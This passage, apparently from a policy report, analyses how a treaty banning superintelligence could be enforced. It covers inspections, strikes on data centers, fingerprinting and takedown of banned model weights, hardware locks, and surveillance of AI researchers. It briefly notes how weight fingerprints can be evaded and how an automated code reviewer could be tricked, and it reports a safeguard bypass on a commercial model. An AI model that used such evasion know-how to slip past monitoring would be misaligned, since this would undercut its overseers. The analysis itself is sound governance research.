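A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees by consensus, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The host and the requesting country must both approve the inspection team. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

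That number is enough when only a few buildings are suspect, but too low for small clusters. Inspectors would need ten years to work through a list of 200 suspect addresses in one country. During the 24 hours, officials at the gate would notice anyone removing a thousand chips, but a technician could still copy a model elsewhere over the network and erase the logs.

Disputes start with a formal question, which the accused government must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centers.

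Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may itself take necessary and proportionate action without waiting for that recommendation. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it may skip them in an emergency. The Council reviews the action afterwards. So one government can decide alone to bomb a suspected data center, even though nobody can inspect it unless the United States and China agree. Because the Council works by consensus, either of those two countries could probably also block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

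Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules both deter cheating and limit abuse. Under their rules, an attacker must publish its reasons, may not seize territory and must stop when the threat is over. They point to Stuxnet, the computer attack that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases support the claim that states act without permission. The treaty would add a promise by all parties not to retaliate. Iran could do only limited harm to the countries that attacked it, so its case is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would keep such a promise after a strike on its own territory.

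A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence of a forbidden project.

### How far the precedents reach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that an international body can monitor sensitive industrial sites for decades. According to Scher and colleagues, it oversees more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. About two cameras per facility can be enough because the uranium itself does not change, and an intact seal shows that nobody has touched it. Chips are harder to monitor because their owner can switch them from permitted to forbidden work by loading a different program, and a camera would show only that the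 chips are still there. AI inspectors would therefore need to measure the chips' activity as well as guard the equipment.

The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles are a better precedent for surprise visits between rivals. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 a year, as Wasil and colleagues note. The inspectors mostly confirmed how many warheads a missile carried or whether a bomber had lost its nuclear role, and both sides knew roughly where to look because only the armed forces owned such weapons. AI chips, however, belong to thousands of companies and universities, and counting them does not reveal how they are used. Access also depended on political relations, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

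Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at every American nuclear power plant. This is good evidence that private industry can live with a permanent government presence. But those inspectors work for the operator's own government, and nobody suspects them of passing reactor designs to a competitor. Under the MIRI draft, some of the inspectors in an American data center would represent China. The American meat industry is a closer match for the power to withhold approval, because slaughter may not go ahead unless a federal inspector is present, but those inspectors are also domestic.

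The challenge inspection comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Through the convention's routine inspections, inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that states declared. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so there is no record of how a country with something to hide responds to one. The version in MIRI's draft would also be harder to start, because every member of its Council would have to agree. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it.

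The precedents support the plan for large, declared data centers much better than the plan for hidden ones. The nuclear record on secret sites is mixed. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA uncover undeclared enrichment in Iran and plutonium production in North Korea, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

### What governments can already do

Governments already have considerable power over the sale of chips. American export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them cover dozens of countries. The State Department's Blue Lantern program checks buyers of exported weapons before and after shipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting it to AI hardware. American banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency, which could look for unusual purchases of chips. Intelligence services can photograph data centers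 anywhere without permission.

The smuggling estimate shows how much smuggling these powers fail to stop. Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but officials have few ways to track it afterward. According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips in late 2025 lacked the firmware (built-in control software) to report their location, and an owner could refuse an update that added it. They listed a working group on location checks among the steps the US government still had to take.

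Most of the remaining powers would be new. No treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter data centers, approve training runs or switch off chips, and the American bill that would let a domestic regulator disable dangerous systems has not passed. Governments would also need domestic authority to move privately owned chips into monitored buildings. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Compensating the laboratory for its forty H100s would cost about $1.25 million at 2025 prices.

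## Could prohibited model weights be found and taken down?

Authorities could remove many copies of a prohibited model from public websites, but they could not find every copy, and a search of private computers would turn up mostly false alarms. Software can now recognise many compressed or retrained copies from their weights, which makes it practical to scan a large hosting site. A takedown would make a model harder to get but would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

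### From a list to a removal order

An authority would list illegal models and compute a fingerprint for each, which is a short code or set of numbers derived from the weights. Scanning software would fingerprint other files the same way and compare the results with the list. If a file matched, the authority would order whoever held it to delete it.

A list of prohibited weights is easiest to write when the model itself is unlawful, as under a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence. A ban on autonomy forbids only some uses of a model, so the authority would have to either prohibit files that also have lawful uses or permit them.

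How intrusive scanning is depends on where it happens. Hosting sites publish their files, so checking them reveals nothing private. Scanning cloud storage would mean checking customers' business files, which the customers may have encrypted. Scanning personal devices would require every laptop and phone to run software that checks the owner's files and that the owner cannot remove.

The largest hosting site, Hugging Face, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). People who upload a model can state which model they built it from, but nobody checks, and in an earlier count more than 60 percent of models had no documented parent.

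### Why exact fingerprints fail

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and the chance that an unrelated file also gives it is about one in 10⁷⁷, so a scan of a billion files would produce no false alarms.

The weakness is that the hash depends on every bit of the file, so changing a single weight in its last decimal place produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Engineers designed hashes this way to reveal tampering, but people alter model weights all the time for ordinary reasons, and the result is a working model whose hash is not on any list. They compress a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits, which can shrink a file of about 15 gigabytes to less than five. They train it further on their own data, which shifts many of the weights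 slightly. They also merge models, roughly by averaging the weights of two or more.

Altered copies of model weights accumulate quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which people had removed the safety limits. Other users had repackaged these models in compressed form an average of 2.4 times each, often under separate accounts and in several formats, and some copies were on other sites. Deleting the original model left all of these copies in place.

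### Recognising altered copies

Similarity matching measures how close two sets of weights are. It works because further training usually moves the weights only a little from where the first long training run left them, while two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. One common measure, cosine similarity, treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

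The result is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with the original, they got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

The tool modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of each model's file, from the same positions in every model, and takes about two minutes to check a model with seven billion weights. If every repository on Hugging Face took that long, a thousand ordinary computers could check the whole site in four days.

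The tool combines cosine similarity with three other measures to estimate the probability that one model derives from another. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, and it picked the correct parent from eight candidates every time. They also compared 107 pairs of unrelated models. The highest probability for any pair was 66 percent, below the 90 percent at which the tool reports a match. The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, because averaging the weights averages the sampled numbers too. In one merge of three models, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published proportions.

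These results are impressive, but the test was small. If the true rate of false alarms were 2.8 percent, a test of 107 pairs would still produce none about one time in twenty. With a 2.8 percent rate, checking all of Hugging Face against a single banned model would produce about 80,000 false alarms. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that their score means only "no errors at this scale". They consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so their tool gives no firm verdict in doubtful cases. They left two harder cases out of the score. In one of these, the tool reported no match for a structurally altered model.

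Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a different fingerprint. For each layer of a model, they square the weights, add up the squares and take the square root, which gives one number per layer. They then measure how closely one model's sequence of numbers follows another's. On more than 110 pairs of models, this method distinguished between models with a common base, separately trained models in the same series, and unrelated models. The earlier methods they tested recognised a common base but often confused the other two relationships. That weakness matters little for takedowns, because a separately trained model is not a copy of the banned one.

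Inspectors cannot read the weights of a model that runs on someone else's server, but they can send it questions and compare its answers with those of the banned model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests a method of this kind on models that have been further trained, merged or pruned (stripped of some weights). Developers can also plant a hidden fingerprint in a model. *EverTracer* (2025) presents one that survived merging better than the alternatives it was compared with. But the developer has to cooperate before release, so planted fingerprints cannot help with models that are already public.

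Methods that compare weights all miss a new model trained on the banned model's answers, because the two have no weights in common. Researchers have also published attacks that defeat fingerprints once thought robust. Similarity matching will therefore work best on people who are not trying to hide anything. That probably describes most people who upload models today, but fewer would be so open once possession became a crime.

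### How false alarms multiply

Suppose a similarity test wrongly flags only one file in a million, which is far better than anyone has demonstrated. Authorities use it to scan a billion files on private computers, 50 of which are copies of a banned model. Even if the test finds all 50, it also flags about 1,000 innocent files, so fewer than 5 percent of its hits are real:

50 ÷ (50 + 1,000) = 4.8%

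The same test works much better on a hosting site because there are far fewer files to check. The table assumes 50 true copies in each place and a test that finds them all.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 2.9 million hosted models | Hits that are real | False alarms among a billion private files | Hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,900 | 1.7% | 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
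| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 95% | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 million | Fewer than 1 | More than 99% | 50 | 50% |

Scanners could reduce the billion by skipping files that are too small to be a useful model or in the wrong format. But someone hiding a model could disguise or encrypt it, so this would mainly reduce the scanning of everyone else's files.

A false alarm is also more intrusive on a private computer. On a hosting site, an inspector can download the suspicious model and compare all of it with the prohibited one, and the uploader may never notice. To check a file on a laptop, someone has to get it from the owner. If one file in a million triggered a false alarm, the authorities would investigate about twenty innocent files for every real copy.

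### The experience with abuse images

Online services already detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a fingerprint of each uploaded picture with a list that child-protection organisations maintain. These fingerprints capture what a picture looks like, so they still match after the picture is resized or compressed. Similarity matching for model weights tolerates changes in a similar way. But while a moderator can confirm an image match by looking at the picture, the reviewer of a flagged model can't recognise it by looking at its weights and has to rely on another technical test.

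In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to extend this kind of scanning to personal devices. Software on each iPhone would have compared photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage. To keep false alarms rare, Apple would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. That safeguard would not work for models, since an offender may have only one banned file.

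In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen computer scientists, including the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, objected that such scanning searches material people have not chosen to share, and that whoever controls the list can extend it to other content without users being able to tell. They also warned that, because the software would be on every phone, anyone could study it to learn how to evade it or make innocent files trigger it. Apple delayed the plan within weeks of announcing it and dropped it in December 2022. All of these objections apply to a scanner for banned models. Its list would be even harder for outsiders to check, because each entry would be a set of numbers derived from a file that nobody may lawfully possess.

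Europe's dispute over scanning private messages shows how hard it is to agree on even a milder measure. From 2021, a temporary exception to EU privacy rules allowed platforms to scan messages voluntarily for abuse material. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states could not agree on an extension. Parliament had wanted to limit scanning to users whom judicial authorities had identified as suspects (cash.ch's *EU-Einigung scheitert*). In July, members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 against renewal, but the renewal survived because rejecting it required an absolute majority of 361 (IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*). The renewed exception runs until April 2028 and does not cover encrypted messaging services (CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*).

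A permanent law is still in dispute. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making detection mandatory, but the member states preferred to keep it voluntary. Talks on 29 September 2026 ended without a deal, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026), written by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning. If the EU cannot agree to require scanning for child sexual abuse images, which almost everyone condemns, a requirement to search private devices for model files seems unlikely unless a disaster prompts it.

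### What a removal order can reach

The best-known attempt to take down weights followed the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices under US copyright law, and hosts such as GitHub removed pages that helped people download the model. But copies kept spreading through peer-to-peer networks, where users send files directly to one another, so no central host can delete them.

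Copyright is a poor basis for a government ban because only the owner can send a takedown notice, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, so the company has no grounds to object to copies. A ban would need its own law that lets a public authority order removal regardless of what the developer wants.

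Article 93 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could work almost immediately for a model that runs only on the provider's servers. The provider of an open-weight model can delete its own download page but cannot control other people's copies. The American bill has a similar limit, because the regulator must know who is running a system to order it disabled.

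*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing existing copies of open-weight models. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120B from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Many were probably repeat downloads by automated systems, but if even one in a hundred left a lasting copy, that would be 30,000 new copies a month.

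Takedowns can still be worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that removal from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Companies are also unlikely to build a product on a file they have to get from an illegal network. Takedowns are therefore more useful against widespread commercial use than against a few determined people, who matter most under a ban meant to prevent a single catastrophe.

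### Controlling retraining and release

If copies cannot be recalled, a regulator can try to stop people from making them more capable, as the MIRI draft does by capping further training. Scher and colleagues concede that released weights will stay in use, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications because these take many chips. The cap of 10²³ FLOP is about 2 percent of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. Someone using sixteen unmonitored H100s would reach it in about 73 days.

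A cap of this kind blocks only large improvements. Removing a model's safety limits or adapting it to a new task usually takes much less computing power. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make harmful changes harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes combining logs of training runs with limits on computing jobs that nobody has vouched for. It also points to legal liability for businesses that deploy modified models. Liability could discourage a company from running a banned agent, but it would not deter an anonymous user with no assets.

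Developers can also act before release, while they still hold the only copy. They can give outsiders partial access first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears, or they can remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe one experiment in which this filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for the training that followed. Filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons. It is less promising where dangerous and useful skills are closely connected, as in computer security and probably also in carrying out long tasks without supervision.

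### Chips that run only approved models

A regulator could also control the hardware instead of the files. Scher describes chips that would block prohibited models by using a list of approved models, a list of banned ones or a limit on model size. He leans towards the list of approved models, because nobody can reliably show that an unfamiliar model lacks a dangerous ability.

This would make exact hashing useful again. A chip would run a model only if its hash was on the approved list. Any change to the model would change its hash, so the new version would be unusable until someone approved it.

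But the same check would block harmless changes. The MIRI draft would let a hospital train a small model on its own records without approval, yet the hospital could not run that model until the authority had examined it. If only one in a hundred of Hugging Face's repositories needed approval, the authority would have 29,000 reviews to do. It could let users make small changes without approval, but then the chip would need similarity matching, which would again produce doubtful cases.

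The main technical objection comes from digital rights management (DRM), the locks that film and software companies use to prevent unauthorised copying. Scher calls DRM the closest precedent and says it has a poor record. A DRM system has to give customers both the locked film and a device that can unlock it, so attackers can study both at leisure. Once one person makes an unlocked copy, everyone else can play it on ordinary equipment.

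The comparison somewhat understates the protection that chip locks could offer. An unlocked film plays on any ordinary device, but an unapproved model would still need a chip that will run it. If breaking the lock meant physically opening each chip, an attacker would have to do this thousands of times to equip a data center. A flaw in the built-in software would be much worse, because one discovery could unlock every chip of that type.

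Chipmakers would also have to provide a trustworthy way for the hardware to report which model it was running. Scher considers this difficult because so much AI hardware and software is proprietary. Approved-model checks would cover only monitored chips with this reporting feature. Someone who already owned an older H100 could keep running gpt-oss-120B, or any altered version that fits in the chip's memory.

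## What controls would fall on AI researchers?

Researchers who make general-purpose AI more capable would have to stop that work, and those in neighbouring fields would have to work under supervision. Under the MIRI draft treaty, governments would punish people for forbidden research, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, and inspectors could track where they work. The burden depends mostly on how many people the rules cover, which could be a few thousand specialists or millions of programmers. Governments have controlled scientific knowledge before, most strictly in nuclear physics. But American courts have seldom let the government forbid publication, and AI methods are already in textbooks.

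### Why chip controls need research controls

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here because better methods let developers do more with the same chips, which weakens a limit on chips. Regulators can anticipate steady progress, but a sudden advance would give them little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress at once. If someone secretly made another advance of that size, 16 H100s could do work that regulators thought required 115.

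Researchers may well still find ways to train AI with less compute, even if a compute cap by itself slows the search. Humans learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist. Researchers might also succeed with something other than deep learning, the training of large layered networks behind today's models, and the alternative might need so little compute that a cap would hardly affect it. More efficient chips would also make enforcement harder, because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

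### Prohibited and controlled research

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI, or let people train it across many small sites that escape monitoring. It also restricts work on better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

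A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and gave the division access to it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division would therefore have to decide which parts of a university course on language models a professor could still teach.

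The article covers methods for training models, but its accompanying notes also mention methods for running finished ones. If the article is read to cover both, a programmer who wrote better software for the purchasing agent could be doing restricted research without training a model.

Under Article IX, each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is banned, penalises violations and gives people a secure way to report a forbidden method they discovered by accident. The draft doesn't specify sentences but requires penalties strong enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues point to the prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

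The article also lists possible international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in a related field, perhaps with someone from the researcher's government present. They could monitor these people's employment, which might reveal a secret project if several specialists in the same technique left for an obscure company. They could also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

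Article IX gives researchers no right to refuse an interview or bring a lawyer. An American could presumably invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination, since the work in question would be a crime. That would protect the researcher but make the interview less useful to the Chinese government.

### Six ways to check on researchers

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban and warns that some may prove undesirable. The methods vary widely in intrusiveness, as six of them show.

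The mildest control would be a signed statement in which five or more employees from different divisions of an AI company periodically attest that nobody there is doing or planning forbidden research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. The statements would cost very little, but members of a well-organised secret project would sign false ones.

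Pre-publication review would require researchers in sensitive fields to submit their results before publishing them. Automated screening could make the review fast, but the requirement would still change how some computer scientists work, because they share their code publicly while developing it.

Inspectors could also oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Many companies already use such software to catch data leaks, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. Automated analysis could limit how much a human reads. Because researchers could use personal laptops for forbidden work, Scher also suggests controlled workplaces. Researchers would work in secured rooms like those governments use for secret documents, without their own phones or computers. The doors would log when they came and went, but researchers could still take home any ideas they had at work.

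Another option is polygraph tests, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require of all their staff, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher thinks that even an unreliable result could prompt further investigation. Officials could also run sting operations, posing as recruiters for a secret AI project to see who accepts. Police use stings against drug dealers and terrorists. Most AI researchers obey the law, and stings would give every researcher a reason to distrust an unusual job offer.

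Scher ranks the methods by a rough judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He puts stings last among the eight methods for dealing with covert projects, and controlled workplaces last among the twelve for organisations that have declared themselves. He prefers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for covert projects, and automated code review for declared organisations. In automated code review, an AI system reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations, so inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. They would, however, have to be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody could trick it.

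### What a criminal ban might achieve

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

The consequences depend on how progress responds to effort. Suppose that methods now improve *r*-fold a year and that the yearly gain shrinks in proportion to the fraction of effort that remains, *f*. The time until a capability needs only a hundredth of today's compute is then

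*t* = ln 100 ÷ (*f* × ln *r*)

With *r* = 3 and full effort, this takes 4.2 years. With a tenth of the effort it takes 42 years, and with a hundredth it takes more than 400. But researchers often duplicate work, so losing 90 percent of them may reduce progress by less than 90 percent. If progress depended on the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would take 13 years and a hundredth would take 42. A ban that worked as well as Scher guesses could therefore delay the erosion of the chip limits by between a decade and several centuries. That range is too wide to plan around, but even a decade's delay would matter.

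The calculation assumes that the remaining researchers are typical, but they might be those in secret state projects, with good equipment and no fear of the police. It also assumes that people do the research, which may no longer be true by the time a treaty takes effect. While people do the research, most secret projects need both experts and chips. Once AI can do it, they would need only chips and a capable enough model, and watching researchers would be much less likely to reveal them.

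### How many people the controls would cover

Scher and colleagues collect several estimates of the number of relevant people. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Technical reports and announcements from six AI developers list 2,708 contributors in total. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 researchers at the top firms, allowing for companies that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

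The next table shows what two of the checks would involve for each group. The illustrative assumptions are that every person has one interview a year, an inspector can conduct 200 a year, and a lie detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people.

| Group | People | Inspectors needed | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted with the largest training runs | 150 | 1 | 8 |
| Researchers at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 | 250 |
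| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 3,500 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |

The last row is conservative, since Scher and colleagues estimate that several million to tens of millions of people have basic skills.

Controls on 5,000 people would resemble the vetting of staff who work with military secrets. They would seriously burden those people, but the rest of the population would hardly notice. Extending them to 10 million would put a whole profession under surveillance, including students and hobbyists.

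Scher and colleagues suggest that states could track a significant fraction of the top researchers, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter. Tracking them would address the danger from established AI companies better than the danger of a sudden advance or a new approach, which was a main reason for restricting research. Scher and colleagues concede that such work might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers might never have worked at a leading company, and a list broad enough to include them would cover mostly people who pose no danger.

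The list would also go out of date. A student who has published nothing this year could be an expert in three years, so the agency would have to keep watching universities even if it interviewed only a few thousand people.

### Secrecy laws and free speech

The strictest American precedent is the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act. Under it, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works at a university and has never seen a government document. Scher and colleagues see this as a model for AI research.

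The rule has been directly tested in court only once. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then printed a letter with similar information anyway, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the question. The best legal support for stopping an AI paper is therefore one trial judge's order.

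Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that a secrecy rule for AI research would probably lead to prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume that such bans are unlawful. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks would meet this standard, because the judge who blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bombs in 1979 knew what the bombs could do, while nobody had seen AI cause comparable destruction when they wrote. The break-ins of 2026 are somewhat better evidence of danger, but they do not show that any particular paper would cause a catastrophe.

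To prosecute someone for publishing a forbidden training method, the government might have to explain the method in open court to prove that it was forbidden. Mark and Scher note that officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline for this reason. That works for employees who could lose a security clearance, but not for graduate students who don't have one.

American rules on cryptography also faced court challenges. Until 1996 the government treated strong encryption software as a military item and restricted its export. A researcher, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that its source code, the version people write and read, was protected speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court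 reached a similar view of source code in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor.

Reasoning by analogy, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech in the United States to protect the algorithms researchers write for training AI, because people read and discuss them. Model weights probably have less protection, since nobody reads them to learn someone's ideas. The Constitution may therefore make it easier to ban a finished model than the research behind it, which is the opposite of what Article VIII needs.

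Some precedents favour the government. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on what software does, even when its code might count as speech. In 2008 a court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack. These cases might support a ban on helping a superintelligence project, but they offer less support for stopping the open publication of a paper.

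A permit system would be easier to defend if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Mark and Scher derive these conditions from cases about licensing speech in general. Scher's pre-publication review could be designed to meet them, but "advances toward superintelligence" is too vague to be a clear standard.

Secrecy orders on patents are a weaker precedent than they first appear. Under a 1951 law, the American government can forbid inventors to disclose, publish or use an invention that affects national security. Scher and colleagues note that it has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. But the orders depend on inventors applying for patents, and AI researchers can publish their ideas online in minutes without doing so.

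Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now demand clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political importance. The ordinary process for making such rules can include 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, they would become about twice as efficient in those 240 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the regulator from much of this process. The exemption would remove researchers' main opportunity to object to a definition before it applies to them.

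Mark did most of this work as a fellow under Scher's supervision, and MIRI describes it as a starting point on a topic outside its team's expertise. It also covers only American law. Other countries give scientists different protections, and some governments could impose the same controls by decree.

### Unclear boundaries and lost science

Researchers who could face prison need to know what is forbidden, but the draft's main test, whether work would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, can be hard even for experts to apply. For example, a hospital might want its scanner software to learn from fewer images. The draft encourages medical research, but a method that needs less data might also work for general AI. The Transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, and a reviewer that year could reasonably have classified it as research on a single application.

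Scher and colleagues would have the Research Controls division answer researchers' questions and update the categories. Scher adds that researchers doing high-risk work could register their plans in advance. Anyone who skipped registration would clearly have broken the rules, and honest researchers would be less likely to break them by accident. But he concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. Reviewers would therefore make mistakes, and cautious reviewers would refuse many harmless projects because approving a dangerous one would be much worse for their careers.

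Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will cause negligible harm outside AI, but expect them to be somewhat broad within it. The restrictions would likely hinder AI safety research, because some of it is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chat assistants much more useful. Under the draft, the ban could end once researchers had a long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend. If the division prohibited research needed for that, the ban could last longer than Scher and colleagues intend.

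Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They could continue most of their research, whereas a ban on autonomous AI would stop many AI researchers from working on the main subject of their careers, possibly for decades.

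### Foreign staff, emigration and pay

Under the "deemed export" rule in American law, a company may need a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in its own office, because the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. Scher and colleagues list the rule among those governments could use to contain restricted research.

In June 2026 the US government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to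 bypass a safeguard that stopped people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities.

To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases (LBC (2026)). The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic announced it, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

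The episode shows that a government can use existing powers to shut many people out of an AI model overnight. It also shows that a rule aimed at some users can affect all of them when a company cannot quickly tell them apart. But it is only a partial precedent for a research ban, because the order limited access to two products and did not stop anyone from publishing. The order also targeted foreigners, while a worldwide ban would have to cover researchers of every nationality.

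Researchers could respond to a ban by moving to a country outside the treaty. To counter this, Scher and colleagues rely on persuading nearly all countries to join and denying AI chips to the rest, rather than on forbidding researchers to travel. Their draft would also require each member state to stop any part of a forbidden project on its territory, even if the company, its employee and the chips were in three different countries. These measures would make emigration unattractive to researchers who need a large cluster, but would do less to deter those who can test their ideas on sixteen chips.

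Governments would also struggle to monitor the employment of researchers who move to countries that do not cooperate, so they might be tempted to stop specialists from leaving. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI researchers and executives from visiting the United States, partly because the travelers might reveal secrets. China wanted to protect its AI industry, but a government enforcing a ban could use the same kind of pressure.

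Governments have also tried to draw scientists away from dangerous work by offering them better alternatives. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, funded civilian projects for former Soviet weapons scientists to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. In 1992 the United States offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both measures avoided surveillance and gave researchers a reason to stay in contact with the authorities.

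Money would probably influence AI researchers less than it influenced former Soviet weapons scientists. The Soviet scientists had lost much of their income, so modest grants made a difference, while AI specialists could find other well-paid work in software. Large governments could afford the $5 billion a year needed to pay 5,000 of them $1 million each, but the money would not persuade someone who considers building superintelligence a mission. The International Science and Technology Center, which funded the Soviet scientists, also depended on its host's cooperation. Russia left in 2015, and the headquarters moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan.

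## Does the vulnerable-world argument justify global surveillance?

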